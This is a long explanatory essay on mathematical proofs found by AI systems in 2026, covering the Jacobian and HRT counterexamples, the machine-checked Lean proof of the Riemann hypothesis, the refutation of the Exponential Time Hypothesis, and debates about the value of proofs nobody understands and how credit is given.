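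The inputs are now five numbers tied together by two equations, whereas the conjecture is about three numbers that vary freely. If a is not 0, the equations determine d and e from a, b and c. If a = 0, they become bc = 1 and b²c = 1, so b = c = 1, while d and e can be anything. Either way, two numbers remain free for each value of a. Tao then finds formulas that cover both cases at once. With x = a and two new variables y and z, they can be written so that

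b = 1 + xy and e = (1 + xy)²z + y²(4 + 3xy),

with similar polynomials for c and d. Alpöge's three coordinates are then just be, 2(ae + bd) and 2ac. Apart from the factors of 2, they are the coefficients of LQ.

The long expansion of the Jacobian is no longer necessary. The map is locally invertible at every point, so its Jacobian is never 0. A polynomial in complex variables that is never 0 must be constant, so we only need the Jacobian's value at one point, and the table above gives −2.

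The three points that go to the same place also make sense now. Their common image, (−1/4, 0, 0), stands for the cubic

X²Y − ¼Y³ = Y(X − ½Y)(X + ½Y),

and each point comes from choosing a different factor as L.

| L | Q | Point (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| Y | X² − ¼Y² | (0, 0, −1/4) |
| X − ½Y | XY + ½Y² | (1, −3/2, 13/2) |
| −X − ½Y | −XY + ½Y² | (−1, 3/2, 13/2) |

The minus signs in the last row are there to make the resultant 1.

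The choice of X²Y remains a piece of luck. If Tao had fixed the coefficient of X³ instead, the condition would be ac = 1, so a could never be 0. But a polynomial in free complex variables that is never 0 must be constant, so three free variables can't describe those inputs. Apart from changes of variable, there is only one other kind of choice, and it fails too. Tao writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why X²Y works. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes a different route and explains which products of x, y and z occur in the map but not their coefficients, while Tao's account gives both.

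His version also lets people see where the idea stops working. The conjecture was still open in two variables when he wrote, and someone who had only Alpöge's formula would not know what to try there. With this version, the obvious thing to try is multiplying two linear polynomials, aX + bY and cX + dY, with ad − bc in place of the resultant. But ad − bc stays the same when one factor is multiplied by λ and the other is divided by λ, so it can't fix the scale.

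### A counterexample that people partly understand

On 6 August Tao posted *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*. Heil, Ramanathan and Topiwala (HRT) had conjectured that if a signal is not zero and has finite total energy, then finitely many copies of it, each with a different combination of time delay and frequency shift, can never cancel out, whatever nonzero weights they are given. The energy must be finite because an endless wave such as sin(2πt) is unchanged by a delay of 1, so the delayed copy minus the original is 0.

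Faulhuber, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear dependence of time-frequency shifts of a Schwartz function*, found a smooth, rapidly fading signal with twelve shifted copies that cancel. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Pro, developed the counterexample and the proof strategy in conversation with them. They started the search, suggested more shifts when it got stuck, and pressed for more elementary arguments.

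The proof has one main idea. Faulhuber and colleagues translate the problem into an equation for an unknown function F with two components,

B(z)F(z − τ) = cF(z),

where B is a 2 × 2 matrix that depends on the shifts and weights, c is a number and τ is a fixed step. For one matrix the solution is obvious. Take a suitable χ that has length 1 everywhere, and let B₀(z) = χ(z)χ(z − τ)*, where the star turns a column into a row and conjugates its entries. Then B₀(z)χ(z − τ) = χ(z), because χ(z − τ)*χ(z − τ) = 1. The matrix B₀ need not come from finitely many shifts, but some B that does is within 1/3 of it everywhere. That is close enough for a solution to survive, after a further correction that makes c constant.

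They also asked why F needs two components, and found that one is not enough. Any continuous function of the required kind with a single component is 0 somewhere, and the equation then forces it to be 0 at each further step of τ. If points that differ by whole numbers are treated as the same, these zeros come arbitrarily close to every point, so the function would be 0 everywhere.

Other repairs were less enjoyable. ChatGPT had covered one stage of the argument, about the smoothness of a solution, in two sentences. These sentences were correct, but Faulhuber and colleagues needed a subsection and an appendix to justify them. The researchers also found a mistake in the proof of one theorem and replaced it with a new argument. They then loosened a bound that ChatGPT had made too strict, which gave them an infinitely smooth signal instead of one with only three continuous derivatives.

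Faulhuber and colleagues' first version relied on a computer calculation with guaranteed error bounds. Tao then pointed out that the calculation isn't needed to show that some counterexample exists, and they added a separate proof of this. They still need the computer to show that twelve shifts are enough. So a reader can understand why the conjecture fails, but has to rely on a calculation for the particular example. With the Jacobian map, anyone can derive the example itself, including its coefficients, from a multiplication.

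Partial understanding was enough for others to build on. In *An intrinsically subcritical four-point counterexample to the HRT conjecture*, Oussa (2026) used the same framework, again with a computer, to reduce the number of shifts from twelve to four. *The critical mixed-arithmetic four-point HRT theorem* (2026) notes that three or fewer shifted copies never cancel, so four is the minimum. Nobody yet has a full list of the sets of shifts that can cancel.

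### Unit distances

In May, OpenAI had announced an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if one picks the distance carefully. For example, 1105 can be written as a sum of two squares in four ways, and each gives eight steps of length √1105, because one can change the signs and the order. So a point far from the edge of the grid has 32 others at that distance, and shrinking the grid makes that distance 1. Each new prime factor like 5, 13 or 17 doubles the number of steps, but the available primes keep getting larger, so the gain fades. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, so the extra exponent shrinks towards 0 as n grows. The OpenAI construction gives n^(1 + δ) pairs with a fixed δ > 0, and a later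 refinement gives more than n^1.014.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians give a short version of the proof that they checked themselves, along with individual reflections. They trace the crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier work in number theory by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, by Golod and Shafarevich, and by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Roughly, the construction replaces the Gaussian integers with much larger number systems that contain many primes of small norm, so the gain no longer fades. A specialist could recognise these ingredients, though nobody had thought to combine them for this purpose.

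More explanations followed. In *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, Bloom (2026) tried to give readers some intuition for where this construction and a related one came from. Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) came out in July. Alpöge wrote a one-page argument that uses more elementary tools to refute the conjecture, with a smaller gain. Buzzard recalls in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that when he first asked whether the counterexample had a Lean proof, the answer was no.

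Counterexamples may be easier to digest than proofs. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports Gowers's point in August that someone looking for a counterexample needs a single object and can keep guessing, while a proof has to cover every case. A counterexample also gives readers a specific object to study. But Scott Aaronson reported in November that human experts had gone through and understood a machine-found proof of a general theorem, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, in the same month the proof appeared. The conjecture implies, roughly, that on most inputs a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary one.

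### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeta function equals 0 only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is ½. It limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he had proved it with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the release as a four-page note and Lean code, with no paper. The code has about 17 million lines, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more than people have ever written in Lean by hand. The code also proves the corresponding statement for the series L(s, χ) that came out of Dirichlet's work on primes in arithmetic progressions.

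The first step in digesting the proof was to check it, which took a day. Mathlib already had a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts had vetted. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers put this statement in its own file and used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted it. One checker, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's table in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

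People need far longer. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says a written version would run to 60,000 pages, which would take one reader about 35 years at the pace Hales hoped for with Almgren's proof. Alpöge had said more than 250,000 pages, but admitted that this was a joke. He suspects that most of the proof is unnecessary, so shortening it is an obvious thing to try. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying in late November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

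Some people have begun by mapping the proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is an interactive map of all 175,187 files. It uses another volunteer's outline to mark where each step of Alpöge's announcement seems to be, and grades the evidence for each match, which ranges from clear to weak. It also uses a program to guess each file's branch of mathematics, but the guesses agree with a language model's reading only about half the time. The map gives specialists somewhere to start reading, but it does not explain why anyone would take a particular step.

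Hundreds of mathematicians went to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Five days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not paid its million-dollar prize for the problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute wants mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it before awarding the prize.

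A readable argument may not explain a formal proof. Phillip Engel wrote a note that streamlines the proof of another of Alpöge's results, and Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that this makes people confident in the statement, but the work of digesting Alpöge's proof and connecting it to the formal one has "just begun".

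### Technical debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that quick, messy code leaves to whoever maintains it. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the MIT mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) applies the term to proofs. He says that AI systems are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. Their proofs may contain important new ideas, but are often cryptic, poorly motivated and full of needless calculation. People's first attempts are often just as bad, but people try hard to improve them. If a company publishes a raw proof, someone else has to clean it up.

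Cohn thinks this also disrupts an exchange that mathematicians rely on. They publish lists of open problems as invitations. Whoever solves one benefits from that guidance, and in return helps others understand the solution and suggests new problems. Cohn had tried for many years to solve a problem that Maryna Viazovska solved. He would have liked to solve it himself, but says her solution was a net gain for him because it opened lines of work he could join. An answer that nobody can follow settles the problem but gives other mathematicians little new understanding or further work to pursue.

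The debt would shrink if AI systems learned to write better, but Cohn's essay suggests that some of it would remain. He thinks nobody can understand anything deeply by passively absorbing an explanation, so readers have to question the ideas and rebuild them for themselves even when the text is clear. The success of self-explanation training fits this view.

Evidence of how well AI systems explain their own proofs comes mostly from reports like these. Faulhuber and colleagues had to expand two sentences into a whole stage of a proof, though they also got simpler arguments by asking for them. Alpöge decided that he couldn't produce anything readable and released only the code. But Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the Jacobian counterexample and confirm some of his calculations, so a system that explains badly when left alone may still be useful to someone who knows what to ask. These few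 cases come from people who use the systems in very different ways, and some of the models are already out of date. A better test would give one group of readers human-written proofs and another group AI-written proofs of the same theorems, then ask both groups the seven kinds of question that Mejía-Ramos and colleagues designed. The mathematicians who did the digesting could also report how long it took, which would give a first estimate of the debt.

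## Deciding what a proof nobody understands is worth

In 1999 Rav imagined an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement is true. According to Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Rav thought it would fulfill all the hopes of Hilbert's followers but also end mathematics. Mathematicians invent methods and concepts while looking for proofs, and an oracle would leave them little reason to look.

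History partly supports Rav. Seidel discovered uniform convergence by examining a proof, and Dedekind invented ideals while trying to restore unique factorisation. But Rav's conclusion about an oracle follows only if people look for proofs mainly to find out what is true. Enriques and Severi kept looking for another proof for decades after Poincaré had proved their theorem. An oracle might help people choose what to prove, since they would not spend years trying to prove something false.

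A machine-found proof offers more than the oracle would, because others can check its argument and may find ideas in it that they can use. If nobody can follow the argument, this advantage shrinks. DeMillo and Lipton think a proof only a machine can read is worth a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified".

### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in seventeen branches of mathematics. An advisory group that includes Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten had recommended the release. OpenAI said that Lean had checked 162 of the manuscripts. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow cautions in *Open No More* (2026) that the system solved under 10% of the problems it tried, so it must have tried several thousand.

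The results included a proof of the unique games conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the approximate answer a standard method gives is as hard as solving the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized* that apparently no human yet understood almost any of the released proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She called the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from AI, and its central construction "alien craziness". When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction was for, it put together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

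### The case against such proofs

DeMillo and Lipton wrote *The Industrialization of Noise* in response to this release. They object that a formal statement can misrepresent the problem, so people have to study the machine's definitions before they learn anything. They also object that the checker itself may be faulty, as the Collatz episode showed. Their last objection applies even if the statement is right and the checker is perfect. They think people value a proof because they can use its techniques elsewhere. If a graduate student can't get a new way of thinking from a manuscript, they say, its utility is effectively zero.

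The objection about statements describes a real but manageable problem. Buzzard found too many cases where OpenAI's Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem, but one person could find them. The computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis have already refuted DeMillo and Lipton's much stronger prediction that, for truly interesting theorems, the definitions will never settle and formal provers will always report failure. Earlier formal proofs refuted the 1979 forecast about program verification in much the same way.

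DeMillo and Lipton make a stronger argument about attention. Producing arguments now takes almost no effort, while reading them takes as much as ever, so a company that posts hundreds of manuscripts is in effect asking mathematicians to put aside their own questions and sort through its answers. They propose that the company choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can defend the definitions and answer questions from the audience.

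De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proof is special as a reason for belief because anyone can in principle check it without taking someone's word for it, even though mathematicians often trust one another in practice. For most of history, people could not prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and they could share those ideas. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that proofs should be intelligible and shareable, and that the flood of formal proofs may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from proof.

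Being able to check a proof yourself used to go together with understanding it, but people can check the Riemann proof without understanding it. Someone who compiles the code relies on a machine rather than on Alpöge's word, as Tymoczko said of the four-colour theorem. So De Toffoli and Duede have a good reason not to call it a proof. The word "empty" in their title needs a further argument, because people can still learn what they wanted to know from something that isn't a proof in the older sense.

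### Could a machine mean something else?

Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, object to proofs by language models using a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit a rule that agrees with addition for those numbers and gives 5 for everything else. Their past answers don't show which rule they were following.

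In the same way, a language model might have used the word "group" correctly every time so far and still differ from human usage in the next case. Tanswell and Berg think greater reliability would not remove this doubt, because a longer record of correct answers would still fit more than one rule. They conclude that a proof by a language model can never give properly mathematical justification, though they accept that people can be very well justified in other ways.

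Tanswell and Berg argue that a model's proof is harder to check than a person's, and they call someone who has to check one a "reverse centaur", a human who serves a machine instead of using one. Their claim about difficulty seems plausible, because referees rely on signs of error such as vague writing, and a model may write just as fluently where its argument fails.

However, Kripke's puzzle is also about people, and we don't usually conclude that people can't justify a sum. Human usage probably stays consistent because other people notice and correct odd answers. A proof assistant does much of this checking for a machine. Lean's kernel applies the same rules to a proof whatever the model associates with "group", so an odd concept can do no harm unless it gets into the formal statement or the definitions. For the Riemann hypothesis, people wrote and vetted the statement and definitions in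 advance. The argument is still strong against manuscripts without Lean code, and against long definitions that a machine wrote and nobody has read closely.

### Is correctness what matters?

Weatherall and Wolfson say that a proof has epistemic value if it can do the jobs that proofs do for mathematicians. They argue that it can have this value without being correct. For example, Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was flawed, but Appel and Haken followed its plan a century later. Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that correctness isn't enough, so generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics.

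Part of their argument concerns the purpose of formal proof. Logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted, so good proofs can usually be formalised. On this view, though, having a formal version is not what makes a proof good. Weatherall and Wolfson admit that many supporters of the standard view would agree that generating correct proofs is not enough.

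A program could print correct proofs that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on forever, and nobody would be better off. It is harder to judge the worth of a correct but unreadable proof when many people have been waiting to know the result. One purpose of a proof is to let others know what they can rely on, and an unreadable proof can do that if they trust the checker.

### The case for them

Almost all truths are worth very little, so the boldest defence of a proof nobody understands, that truth is valuable whether or not anyone grasps why it holds, is incomplete. Hardy's fact about 8712 and 9801 is as true as the prime number theorem. Anyone who thinks the Riemann hypothesis is more worth proving than Hardy's fact has to appeal to something besides truth, such as its connections with other questions.

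The Oxford mathematician András Juhász gives a more practical defence in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He thinks the aim of research is to increase public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure with AI in weeks but refused because they valued the slow human process. He argues that if the problems mathematicians study matter to the public, it is wrong to exclude AI, and if they don't, it is unclear why the public should pay for them.

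This is a good argument against banning AI from famous problems, as Juhász intended, but it does less to show that an unreadable proof is valuable. A drug works on patients who don't understand it, but most theorems help the public only after people have done something with them. Juhász himself relies on a model producing a "checkable, human-readable proof" instead of a yes-or-no answer, so that others can study and generalise its techniques. There is also a third possibility besides his two, which is that a problem can matter chiefly for the methods people develop in trying to solve it, as Rav thought. Juhász replies that if reaching a goal does damage, one should question how important the goal was.

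A third defence is that understanding often comes after a proof. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) describes a test that Gowers proposed in August. He would be impressed by machine proofs whose methods are new and surprising but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". If that is the right test, we can't judge a proof until some time after it appears.

Readers have often needed the same patience with human proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student in 1985 on a manuscript by Johan Håstad about simple circuits. He checked every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition, he "had nothing". He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof that built on one by Alexander Razborov. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026),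 William Gasarch, who shares a blog with Fortnow, predicts that people will read the proofs in the October release, repair them where necessary and produce enlightening versions, and that each of these will take time.

Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, uses a historical example to argue that insight matters more than a settled answer. Niels Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois later explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Klainerman says that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. The example also shows that a settled answer need not end the search for understanding, since Galois looked for the reason after Abel had proved the result.

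All this assumes the proof contains something for people to find. Gamburd distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs that nobody could read in a lifetime. He puts OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof in the first group, and expects machines to produce the second kind before long, because they are rewarded for proofs that pass the checker, whether or not those proofs are legible. Gamburd also quotes the number theorist Peter Sarnak, who gives some reason for optimism. Sarnak expects that a system with no access to human theories would fail to prove deep theorems whose known proofs depend on such theories. If so, a machine that does prove them is probably using concepts that people already have or could learn. The unit-distance construction, whose ingredients number theorists recognised, fits this better than the construction that baffled Moshkovitz.

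### Four things to gain

Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, separate four parts of mathematical work instead of giving a single verdict. Knowledge is the stock of results available to the community, with the arguments and evidence for them. Understanding is grasping how ideas are connected well enough to ask and answer questions about them. Making sense is slower because it means fitting whole bodies of knowledge into the rest of mathematics, which may have to change as a result. Their example is the move from classical algebraic geometry to schemes. Figuring out is finding the language and questions that first make a confused area intelligible, as Robert Langlands did in a seventeen-page letter to Weil whose ideas people are still working on.

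On this account, mathematicians gained knowledge when the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the Riemann proof, because they could then give public reasons for accepting the theorem. Working out which of the proof's ideas matter, and where else they might lead, is a separate job. This seems a fair description, though Hadari and Koberda set aside the relative worth of the four.

They also explain why the release felt strange to many readers. A mathematical paper used to be evidence that its author understood the subject, and now it need not be. Some of OpenAI's papers contain sophisticated explanations, but a good explanation no longer shows that the people who posted it understand the result.

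If understanding consists of abilities, as in Avigad's account, and a computer program can have those abilities, then a system that answers questions about a proof may understand some of it even when no person does. Astra answered Moshkovitz's questions about at least one part of the construction. Such a system could also help people understand the proof. But finding a proof doesn't show that the system understands it. Someone has to test that separately, with questions like those given to students, and the system's answers are useful to other mathematicians only while they have access to it.

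### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A case from theoretical computer science makes it possible to test these arguments. It involves a problem called 3-SAT. A formula such as

(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w)

has variables that can be true or false, and the problem is to decide whether some choice makes the whole formula true. Here, making x false and y true is enough. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. Cleverer algorithms take time 2^(cn) for some c smaller than 1. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that c can't get arbitrarily close to 0. More exactly, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it, there is some c > 0 such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn), even allowing extra factors that grow only like a power of the formula's length. This is the Exponential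 Time Hypothesis, or ETH.

Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. One such problem is deciding whether a network drawn without crossing lines has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. A 3-SAT formula of size s can be quickly turned into such a network with about s² points, which has a round trip exactly when the formula can be true. An algorithm that solved the problem for networks of n points in time 2^(n^0.4) would then solve formulas in time 2^(s^0.8). If ETH is true, that is impossible, so no such algorithm exists. Hundreds of results, perhaps thousands, have this form.

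On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ETH is false. Its algorithm takes time of about

2^(Cn · log log n / √log n)

for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is still 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰, and 0.13 when n is 2^10,000. Anthropic posted its own refutation the same day. Lean accepted a proof of a slightly weaker bound, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirmed that its formal statement expresses the intended result.

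### What the bare answer changed

Two days later, Fortnow had not checked the proof himself but thought it safe to call the hypothesis "toast" in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis had implied, for example, that finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes exponential time in n. Results like this immediately lost their support, though they may still be true. Gasarch, Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi had just published a book about such results, and Fortnow called the book "badly timed".

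So an unread proof can be useful, at least when other people have been relying on the answer. Researchers needed to know that ETH was false, and they could act on this before they knew why. DeMillo and Lipton write in *The Industrialization of Noise* that interesting results that assume a conjecture remain valid whether or not the conjecture is true. This is literally correct, since "If ETH is true, the friends problem is hard" remains a true sentence. But because ETH is false, the sentence no longer gives anyone a reason to think the problem is hard.

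But most of the work behind these results was worth keeping. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recovers many of the results from an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. The new algorithm does not contradict SH, because for large n its exponent is smaller than cn for any c but larger than n^0.99.

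The network example shows how the repair works. Time 2^(s^0.8) is also faster than SH allows, so if SH is true, no algorithm can solve the problem in time 2^(n^0.4). The same reasoning rules out time 2^(n^c) for every c below ½. ETH also ruled out exponents closer to √n, such as √n/log n, but this argument from SH does not. Brunner and colleagues prove the general result. If a reduction turns formulas of size s into problems of size s^b, then SH rules out algorithms that take time 2^(L^(1/b−ε)). They can't recover bounds that depended on logarithmic factors in the exponent.

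A yes-or-no answer would not have been enough for this. If the oracle had said only that ETH is false, the best algorithm could still have taken time 2^√n, which would have made SH false too. Someone could have asked the oracle about SH next, but only after thinking of the question. Brunner and colleagues needed to know the running time, which is part of the theorem's statement, but not how the algorithm achieves it.

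The running time also shows where the refutation stops. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems in which someone has to choose a set of points in a network that are all connected to one another by paths within the set. A natural way to express this in a formula gives each point a pointer to another one, which takes about n log n variables. Putting n log n in place of n in the new bound gives an exponent of roughly

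n · √log n · log log n,

which is larger than n. Trying all 2ⁿ sets is faster, so the new algorithm doesn't help, at least by this route. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem.

### What came after the answer

Understanding followed quickly. By the time Fortnow wrote, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the best bound. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass found a more elementary one in November, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, noted that it was simpler than the originals. The same month, Siggy (2026), a blogger with a doctorate in physics, outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. In this case, people started looking for better proofs within two days of getting the answer, although Rav had feared that answers would take away the reason to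 look for proofs.

They also learned things that the statement doesn't contain. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) works out from the structure of the method how large a problem must be before the method beats older algorithms. No algorithm of the same general type gains anything on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. Szeider's figure for OpenAI's best version is 2^131,071, below which the algorithm tries every possibility. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Nobody will ever solve a practical problem faster with these algorithms, so the cancer analogy fits them badly. They are valuable for what researchers can learn from them about computation.

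This case was favourable to machine-found proofs in two ways. Hundreds of results depended on the answer, so specialists dropped other work to study the proof, and its main idea was simple enough for people to rewrite in days. The case is therefore poor evidence about the Riemann proof, which nobody has yet managed to shorten, or about manuscripts on questions few people were asking.

Weatherall and Wolfson's main point therefore holds. Correctness alone did not make the refutation valuable, since refuting a hypothesis that nobody used would have changed very little. But its additional value came at first from the question rather than the proof, which their emphasis on methods and ideas tends to obscure. Hadari and Koberda's distinctions fit the events well. The announcement gave computer scientists knowledge, O'Donnell and others provided understanding, and the return to a hypothesis from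 1990 was part of making sense of the change. DeMillo and Lipton's warning about attention also holds, since ETH attracted leading specialists partly because it was famous.

A useful way to judge any other proof that nobody understands is to ask what would change if the answer had come from Rav's oracle. For the unique games conjecture, a good deal would change, because many hardness results assumed it and no longer have to. The same goes for the Riemann hypothesis, which other theorems assume. For most of the 372 problems, the bare answer probably changes little outside a small group of specialists, and almost all the value of the proof will depend on whether someone finds an idea in it that other people can use.

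## Giving credit and training new mathematicians

Mathematicians have seldom built careers on finding usable ideas in other people's proofs. Hiring committees and prize juries give most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first. Even Hardy, who cared deeply about depth and beauty, called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

### Why the first proof gets the credit

This custom has practical advantages. A theorem has an author and a date, and specialists can check it whatever they think of the author. Committee members who can't judge whether a candidate's definitions are deep can still find out whether the candidate solved a problem that others had failed to solve. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, grants that the custom limits arbitrary judgements and nepotism, but he thinks it rewards the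 wrong part of the work.

He uses his own career as evidence. He became well known for solving a classical conjecture about reflection groups, but he thinks his better work was a pair of definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. Once he had them, stating and proving the main theorem was easy, and one of them was also the key to solving the conjecture. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

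Credit for being first can also stop useful work. Bessis announced his favorite theorem as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote down a proof. He now thinks this was a mistake, because once he had claimed the result, nobody else had a reason to write it up. Jaffe and Quinn made the same complaint earlier about announcements without proofs.

Mathematicians put up with all this because a hard theorem was good evidence of a new concept. Bessis quotes Scholze, who cares most about definitions but says that people can't find the right ones by pure thought and need a problem that forces them to isolate a new idea. So a committee could reward the idea by rewarding the theorem.

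### When proofs become cheap

Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a mathematical problem is "kind of a proxy for measuring progress", and that the process of solving it often matters more. He developed his view of what has changed in a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, calls the traditional state of the subject "Math 1.0" and thinks that too much emphasis on using AI to solve open problems has produced its present state. He hopes for a "Math 2.0" in which people use AI to sustain the mathematical community and to support the role of mathematical understanding in real-world applications.

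If solving problems is a proxy for understanding, it is useful only while solutions also give people understanding. When a machine can solve a problem without giving anyone a new idea, the number of solved problems partly measures who has the most computing power. The proxy still has some use, since computer scientists understood the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within weeks. But the people who simplified the refutation were not the people who announced it, so a system that rewards only the first proof would give them no credit.

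Bessis expects AI to do especially well at what he calls the Overhang, the results that would follow from connecting ideas already in print. A mathematician reads perhaps a few hundred papers in a career, out of millions, while a language model can train on nearly all of them. After inventing one of his two definitions, Bessis discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant field, and he suspects that a good language model could have spotted the resemblance first. People who make such connections usually also introduce new concepts and questions, which gives others something to connect later. If machines only connect existing ideas, there may be fewer connections left to find.

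People who do the slower work can miss out on credit when someone else finishes first. A group of mostly early-career mathematicians had spent almost two years preparing a formal proof of Viazovska's theorem on packing balls in eight dimensions. In early 2026, the company Math Inc. used their preparation and its own AI system to finish first, then went on to the 24-dimensional case. Bessis calls the resulting 200,000 lines of code an orphan because they have no clear interface through which other projects could use them. Someone could still turn the code into good library mathematics, but the company already has the credit for the first formalisation. Patrick Massot, an expert in formal proof, advised young people to choose less shiny projects that companies are less likely to destroy.

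Bessis also imagined an AI lab spending billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and producing a two-million-line Lean proof. Mathematicians who complained that nobody understood it would look like sore losers. He thought something like this might happen in about a year. Alpöge's proof arrived before the end of 2026 and had more than eight times as many lines.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

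The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for determining whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. In both cases an outside force may act on the fluid, and it matters a good deal whether the proof needs such a force.

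According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, both teams that competed in 2026 built on earlier work by the Spanish mathematicians Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, his doctoral adviser. The pair construct a flow from infinitely many layers. The force on each layer is smooth, but the combined force may not be. By 2023 they had a blowup for the Euler equations with a rough force, which was not enough for the prize.

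Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge worked on the problem for most of a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August and, a week later, a Lean proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof he saw the most horrendous he had ever read, and the two planned to write a better one.

The rest comes mainly from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents (copies of the model working together) found a blowup for the unforced Euler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 found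 a blowup with a smooth force. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce the Lean proof.

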